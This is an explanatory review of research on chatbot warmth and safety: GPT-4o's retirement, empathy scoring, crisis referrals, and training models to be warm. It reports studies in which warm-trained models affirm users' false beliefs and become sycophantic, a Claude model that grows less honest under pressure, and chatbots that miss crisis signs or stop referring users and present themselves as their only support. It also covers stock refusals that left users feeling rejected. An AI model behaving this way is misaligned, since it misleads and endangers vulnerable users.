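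A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. The users in them included someone grieving, a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot, and a manipulative user who wants unsafe medical advice. Each scenario had ten fixed user messages, which began with a disclosure, moved to requests for advice and signs of attachment, and ended with a resolution. Every model went through each scenario five times, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 replies in total. An LLM judge then scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities, taking the earlier messages into account.

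| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | < 0.001 |
| Boundary safety | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | 0.062 |
| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | 0.582 |

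The last column is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the models were the same. Empathy did not differ significantly overall, and the newer models scored slightly higher in the mental health scenarios. Crisis detection improved with each successive model, but advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals) declined.

Scores fell much lower at some points in a conversation than the overall averages show. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's average score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When the user had panic attacks, GPT-4o scored much higher on the safety of its advice, at 9.68 against GPT-5-mini's 7.64. These figures come from only five runs of each scenario, but the gaps are large.

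Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. Their main explanation is that GPT-4o was less predictable, so it may occasionally have shown striking understanding, and people tend to remember the high points of an experience. But most of its unpredictability was in detecting crises. Its empathy scores had a standard deviation of 0.73, against 0.63 for GPT-5-mini, and the significant differences in variability were in qualities other than empathy. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more (0.81), yet users mounted no comparable campaign for it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few ordinary users talked to it.

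### Whether users were mistaken

A rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations puts GPT-5-mini's true empathy score between 0.13 points below GPT-4o's and 0.33 points above it, with 95% confidence. A large loss of empathy, as the judge measured it, is therefore unlikely, but it is much less certain that the judge measured what users felt was missing.

The criteria for empathy were emotional attunement, validation and reflecting the user's emotional state. A reply that restates the problem and calls the user's feelings valid meets these criteria, or appears to, but may still sound like a leaflet. GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored highly for "You're not broken". All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room to distinguish a competent reply from one a user would remember for months. No people rated the replies, so it is unknown whether users would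 have agreed with the scores.

Every model had instructions to be "warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations", which could also have hidden a difference. If GPT-5 was colder mainly by default, asking for warmth may have removed much of the contrast. ChatGPT users had a different system prompt, and many had a long history with the chatbot.

Another problem is that Keeman and Keeman tested neither GPT-5, the subject of the August 2025 complaints, nor GPT-5.2 Instant, the default by the time OpenAI retired GPT-4o. They describe GPT-5-mini as the default for free users, but OpenAI's notes name the full-size GPT-5 and its successors as the defaults. A mini version was the fallback for people who had reached their usage limit.

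There is also a conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. Michael Keeman founded Keido Labs, which develops, runs and sells the scoring tool, EmpathyC. The company benefits if the tool's scores seem to reveal what users can't see, and nobody had yet validated the tool independently against experts' ratings. Neither problem makes the scores wrong, and Keido Labs had no funding from OpenAI.

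Users may have been right that something was missing, even if "empathy" was the wrong word for it. The results better support the idea that a model can notice danger without validating people less, since GPT-5-mini detected crises more reliably than GPT-4o and did not score lower on empathy.

### The loss of a familiar voice

Some of the distress over GPT-4o may have had little to do with wording. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates. One was the release of GPT-5, and the other was Replika's abrupt removal of erotic roleplay in February 2023, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

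The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common, with users describing their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". About 20% of these posts on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

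These are shares of posts rather than people, and someone who is upset may post five times in a week while a contented user may have no reason to post. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are not typical and that such terms are not a clinical assessment.

Replika users grieved when the company removed a kind of interaction, and that loss could explain their grief even if the replies had not become more formal. The GPT-4o that its admirers mourned was itself formulaic. In the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 69% of its replies to Reddit posts followed the full template, and a Platformer writer disliked its constant "it's not X — it's Y". People can evidently become attached to a formulaic voice if it is the one they know.

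Lin found signs of both causes. Some users posted side-by-side screenshots of the two models' replies and argued that GPT-4o's were better, which is a complaint about the text. Others had named their GPT-4o and missed "a voice, a rhythm, and a spark" that they could not find in another model. Lin argues that after months of conversation, even a fresh copy of GPT-4o could not have replaced the one they had named.

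To separate the two causes, researchers could ask long-time GPT-4o users and newcomers to talk to both models and rate how genuine each one seems. Then

effect of familiarity = (GPT-4o − GPT-5 for long-time users) − (GPT-4o − GPT-5 for newcomers)

If long-time users rated GPT-4o 1.5 points higher and newcomers rated it 0.5 points higher (hypothetical values), about 0.5 points would come from how the models write and about 1 point from familiarity. This would be only an estimate, because people who liked GPT-4o's style from the start were probably more likely to become long-time users.

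Companies can reduce the shock of an update without changing the new model's tone. Platformer argued that people should have at least several months to switch models. OpenAI now generally keeps a model available for 90 days after releasing its successor, and in March 2026 it said it was trying to preserve a "familiar and stable experience" across updates.

A chatbot's voice can also change in the middle of a conversation as a safety measure. In October 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user had selected another non-reasoning model, presumably including GPT-4o. Someone who had just confided in a familiar chatbot could then get a reply in a different style when they were least able to cope with the change.

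### Refusals and crisis-line referrals

A refusal or a phone number may be the most clinical reply a distressed user can get. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) collects people's reactions to stock messages such as "I can't continue this conversation" or a suggestion to call the US crisis line. People called these messages "awkward", "arbitrary" and "unsettling", and some took them as outright rejection. One described having to "fight with AI to get empathy". *Even GPT Can Reject Me* argues that an abrupt refusal can itself do harm, because it may leave a person in severe distress isolated just after they have opened up.

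The concern is reasonable, but the paper's argument is conceptual. It draws the reactions from earlier research and does not measure how many people feel rejected, or how many of them call the number anyway.

The argument for such messages is that missing a crisis can do far more harm than sounding cold. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, the model that users called warm overlooked a teenager's self-harm more often than any other. Keeman and Keeman also note that Character.AI banned users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

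Many people ignore referrals. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them the number, and that those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. The paper therefore tests what chatbots do when a user declines a referral.

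Researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each one, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every referral, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and then changed the subject to medieval history. A referral meant any suggestion to contact someone outside the chat, including a friend.

In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot made a referral in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped making referrals after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals. In one example, Claude Opus 5 first gave crisis line numbers, and when the user declined them, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", and asked about the user's safety.

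Many users would surely prefer that reply to a repeated telephone number. But the reply no longer points to any other help, and it implies a lasting presence, which Branch and Covaci criticised when another chatbot promised to stay with a user. Across the 17 chatbots, the sooner a chatbot stopped making referrals, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (correlation −0.80).

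However, chatbots that kept repeating a referral did not always ask about the user's safety. After the change of subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about it in only 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was nearly as persistent with referrals, asked in 90.7%. The four Claude models rarely repeated a referral, but they asked about safety in almost every reply while the user was refusing help.

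Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of five product lines, and in all five the newer version stopped making referrals sooner. In OpenAI's two lines, average persistence fell by about half. The researchers could not determine why. Developers may have been responding to complaints about preachy replies, or to criticism that chatbots insert crisis numbers where they don't belong. The tests used the models without the instructions and extra safety systems that consumer apps may add, so those apps may behave differently. No real users took part, so the study doesn't show how someone in distress would feel after repeated referrals.

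### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

A chatbot can also seem clinical when it reminds a user that it is only a program. During the refusals, the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested acknowledged their own limitations in an average of 35.5% of replies. Newer versions did so less often in four of the five product lines.

In experiments with source labels, people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, so a reminder in the middle of a painful conversation could have a similar effect. But those participants read a label on a single reply, whereas someone who has used an AI companion for a year already knows what it is. For that person, the reminder adds no information, and the hurt may come from its timing. A reminder such as "I'm an AI, so I can't check on you tonight. Who could?" (an invented example) at least gives a reason for mentioning that the companion is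 an AI.

People loved GPT-4o even though it kept firm boundaries. When the manipulative user in the Keeman and Keeman study applied emotional pressure, GPT-4o kept a perfect score for maintaining its position as an AI through the first six replies, while the two newer models' scores slipped to 8. Keeman and Keeman suggest that its steady refusal to overstep, as when it told people to ask their doctor about medication, may have felt like care. This is hard to reconcile with reports that referrals felt like rejection, unless the difference lies in how the chatbot words the referral and whether it keeps talking afterwards.

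### Safety without the stock phrases

Suicide prevention training for laypeople offers one model for better wording. Trainees learn to bring up suicide openly, persuade the person to get help and put them in touch with someone who can provide it. A central part of persuasion is finding out what is stopping the person from getting help. Of the 8,818 replies in which the chatbots urged users to seek outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2%) asked about such barriers.

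If a user declines to call a crisis line, a chatbot might reply, "We can keep talking. What puts you off calling them?" This curiosity-oriented question keeps the subject of outside help open, and it can reveal the user's reason, which repeating the number would not. That reason could change what the chatbot should suggest. Someone who can't face a phone call may be willing to text, while someone who had a bad experience with a helpline may prefer to contact a relative.

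Nepal and colleagues assessed the replies against four principles they drew from clinical guidelines, expert consensus and this kind of training: asking about barriers, naming specific sources of help, being open about the chatbot's limits, and persisting more when the danger is greater. None of the 17 chatbots combined persistence, attention to safety, openness about limits and questions about barriers. The researchers suggest that chatbots might borrow from the training, but they consider the right response to a refusal an open question and note that nobody has tested which kind of follow-up best encourages people to seek help. Users may not be most likely to call in response to the wording they like best.

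Some safety measures can also operate outside the reply. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adults name a trusted contact. If automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of suicide, ChatGPT may notify that person and encourage them to check in. A chatbot with this backup might not need to repeat a crisis number as often. But the feature protects only people who chose a contact in advance, and some users may confide less if they know a reviewer could read what they wrote.

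## How models are trained to be warmer, and whether they become less accurate

Developers can make a chatbot warmer by changing its instructions, retraining it, or adjusting the numbers inside it while it runs. They intend to change only its style, but the same internal numbers produce both its tone and its factual claims, so training that alters one may also alter the other.

### Ways to change the tone

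A system prompt is the cheapest way to make a model warmer, but users can partly undo its effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) simulated users who asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, for example to "act more like a tool". Models whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

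In December 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT settings that let users choose "More", "Less" or "Default" for warmth and for enthusiasm, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025). *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (Çıtak, 2025) describes the settings as a response to complaints that earlier models were too sycophantic or too cold.

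Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Developers can have another model rewrite the replies in ordinary conversations to be warmer, then train on the rewritten conversations. In preference training, they instead reward the warmer of two replies.

Steering leaves the trained model as it is and intervenes while it writes. At each stage of its calculation, or layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, *h*. Kirk and colleagues looked for a list *v* that would push these numbers towards friendlier replies:

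*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

The researchers found *v* using thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They adjusted *v* until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the others more probable. The multiplier λ sets how much of *v* is added to *h*. For example, with λ = 0.5, an invented *h* of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and a *v* of (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) give (2.2, −0.9, 0.2). The simulated users who asked for a different manner moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

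### What developers ask for

The Model Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior." When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and said this style could be adapted.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, started what it calls character training with Claude 3, aiming for traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic now aims for, and the company uses the document in training. A commentator's list, *Listing the virtues from Claude's "Constitution"*, includes care, friendliness, understanding and being nonjudgmental, along with honesty and candour. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's lead authors, told Axios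 that saying "something that's hard to hear" can be a way of caring for someone, as long as it isn't harsh (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

Anthropic publishes some character scores in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Claude models, not users, assign these scores. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of charts in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, shows that model scoring higher than its predecessors on three positive traits. The scores fell within narrow ranges: 7.1 to 7.9 for being good for the user, 7.0 to 7.7 for supporting the user's autonomy, and 6.9 to 7.6 for creative mastery.

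Anthropic has also studied the values Claude expresses in real conversations. The sample was 309,815 conversations from May 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic reduced thousands of values to a few axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. This suggests that the two tend not to appear together, but it isn't evidence that warmth makes Claude careless. The same model would express different values to a grieving user who needs comfort and a user who needs a proof checked rigorously.

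### Training five models to be warm

To find out whether warmth itself causes errors, researchers have to change a model's tone and compare the changed model with the original. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

The researchers began with 1,617 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, which contained 3,667 replies. They balanced the conversations evenly across factual, technical, creative, advice, refusal and other categories so that the models would not learn to be warm in only one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply with more empathy, validation and informal language. The researchers told it to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and compared a sample of 50 rewritten replies with the originals.

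On 1,500 new prompts, the models' SocioT Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore tested the models after two passes. Checking the scores against human ratings was a sensible precaution. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, later found that SocioT agreed with people about which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time, less often than a coin toss would. (Warmth and empathy are different things, but not that different.)

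The original and warm models then gave free-form answers to questions from four tasks. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgments.

| Task | What it tests | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
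| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models had been wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the relative increase averaged 60.3%. For example, a model that goes from 10 wrong answers in a hundred to 16 makes 60% more errors, but its error rate rises by 6 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average in its results.

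Some of the errors were dangerous. Coughing can't stop a heart attack, but when asked whether it can, a warm model might call it "an interesting response" and add that it sometimes provides relief, according to a summary by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Sad users and false beliefs

To make the same questions read more like messages from people who confide in a chatbot, Ibrahim and colleagues added sentences about, for instance, the user's mood or a wrong answer the user believed. In their example, a user who is "feeling down about everything lately" thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

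| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Users' sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models by 60%, but anger and happiness made no significant difference. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. This is the most worrying result for AI companions, because a sad person with a mistaken idea about themselves or their health is a fairly typical user. A developer who tested only neutral questions would underestimate the problem.

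### Whether warmth was the cause

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and school mathematics tests, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 percentage points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

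The best control was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Compared with the original models, the cold ones ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. This suggests that training on these conversations wasn't enough to cause the warm models' extra errors. However, cold replies differ from warm ones in more than warmth, as the researchers acknowledge, and training a model to be direct might itself make it more accurate.

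Telling the models to be warm in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The results are harder to interpret because the warmth training included validation. A model that learns to validate feelings in thousands of replies may also start to validate beliefs. The experiment tested a common kind of warmth, but it did not test whether a warm model trained to disagree kindly would make the same mistakes.

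### The case against blaming warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that the training data caused much of the loss of accuracy. In October 2026, they reported an experiment that also fine-tuned models on the original replies, with no change of tone, a control that Ibrahim and colleagues had not included. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, nearly ten times its original size, and trained three small models on it. The table gives the change in accuracy from the model before fine-tuning, in percentage points.

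| Task | Llama 3.1, no tone change | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, no tone change | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, no tone change | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

The average loss across these nine comparisons is 6.3 points without a change of tone and 5.9 points with warm replies, so warm rewriting did not add to the average loss in these models. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the long, chatty conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

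This fairly challenges the idea that a warm model's factual errors must come from its warmth. But it doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models stayed so accurate after training on the same kind of conversations. Model size may be part of the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of GPT-4o and of models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only models with about 8 billion, using far more data and a higher learning rate. The one model that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* experiment was also the smallest.

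The test format also matters. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text. In a multiple-choice test, a model can only pick an answer, so it can't call a dangerous myth "interesting" as it could in free text.

The finding about sad users with false beliefs holds up best. Shi and colleagues tested sycophancy mostly on matters of opinion, such as politics and philosophy, and the untrained models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time, which left little room for a warm model to do worse. They also put emotional sentences around factual questions, and warm training did not make the models' accuracy more sensitive to these additions. The untrained Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis support instead of an answer, while a warm version's fell only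 from 53% to 49%. However, the warm version had learned from examples that resembled the test questions. A direct test would have added sad sentences to the questions for the models trained without a change of tone, but nobody ran one.

### Warmth only where it fits

Shi and colleagues also tried eight system prompts on 11 datasets, including ones on mathematics, code, medicine, safety and counselling. Four prompts increased the warmth step by step. A fifth, taken from Ibrahim and colleagues, told the model to write as the user's "closest and most supportive friend" whatever the subject. The other three made warmth conditional.

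GPT-4o-mini's mathematics scores fell steadily, from 91.5% with the plainest prompt to 86.1% with the warmest of the four and 84.6% with the supportive-friend prompt. Llama's mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6% with the supportive-friend prompt, perhaps because the long instructions helped it organise its reasoning. But its medical reasoning score halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%. GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score dropped from 73.2% to 62.0%, though some of that drop may be due to the test's exact-match scoring, which can mark a correct but chatty answer wrong.

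Conditional prompts avoided much of the damage but could overcorrect. One told the model to be warm about emotional matters but not to "add unnecessary warmth" to factual ones. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 3.35 out of 5 for empathy in replies to people seeking counselling, lower than the 3.67 it scored with a prompt that banned emotional language.

Training on conditional warmth was more promising. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples and matched the tone to the situation: direct for mathematics and law, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with only warm answers. On a test of whether a model will assert something it doesn't believe, the conditionally warm versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 15, 29 and 7 points higher than the uniformly warm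 ones.

The reply to Ibrahim and colleagues partly supports them, because the uniformly warm models were less honest under pressure. It's hard to say how much of the gap comes from warmth, since the test had only 125 items and the firm examples may have taught the other models to stand their ground as well as to change their tone. The firm examples also had a drawback, as the uniformly warm models had the highest empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons.

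### How much warmth people want

Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of relationship-seeking, while most researchers have compared only a warm chatbot with a cold one. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama with λ set between −1 and 1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either their personal lives or government policy. The table compares the versions that sought a relationship with those that avoided one, on scales from 0 to 100.

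| Rating | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |

Appeal peaked at λ = 0.5 and declined at the highest setting. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people recoil when a machine displays too much emotion or claims experiences it can't have had. This would fit Seitz's finding that statements of feeling made a health chatbot seem less authentic. But raising λ increased humour, invented life stories and self-disclosure together, so the trial can't show which of them put people off.

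The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. People in every group felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even as people became sadder about the conversations ending. After a month, those versions had no detectable effect on users' emotional or social health.

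A developer who trains on preferences from single conversations therefore measures warmth when people find it most attractive. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, more than halfway to the peak.

Whether a chatbot remembered earlier conversations mostly made little difference to people's ratings. But among people whose chatbot had no memory of them, the relationship-seeking versions seemed to remember more, by 13 points, which suggests that people can mistake a friendly manner for attention.

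### Agreement and genuineness

Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. People who liked a friendlier version may have liked it partly because it agreed with them.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied agreement and warmth separately. Its chatbot either adjusted its position to match the user's or kept a balanced view, and it either offered praise and positive emotion or stayed neutral. The user whose manager moved the presentation could get praise without agreement ("You kept your temper, which can't have been easy. Your manager may not know you minded, though") or agreement without praise ("Yes, that was unfair"). If agreement makes warmth seem less genuine, matching the user's position should reduce a complimentary chatbot's perceived authenticity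 more than a neutral one's.

There is good reason to expect that over time. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong (invented figures). If a user is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chatbot's agreement raises the chance that they are right from 50% to only about 54%. A user who notices this has little reason to value the agreement, and may start to question the kindness that comes with it. Zhang and Li's interviewee who complained that her companion never challenged her had been using one for a year. But in a first conversation, agreement may feel like being understood, because the user hasn't yet seen the chatbot agree with everything.

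In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

Anthropic tests Claude by asking about things that don't exist, both directly ("Does X exist?") and in questions that assume they do ("How is X usually applied?"). Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, rejected the false premise in both forms more consistently than the other Claude models tested. However, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to say something false when instructed to if the harm seemed low. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than its predecessor, but adds a caveat about discouraging, "wet blanket" responses, which, if constant, make a chatbot as poor a listener as constant praise does.
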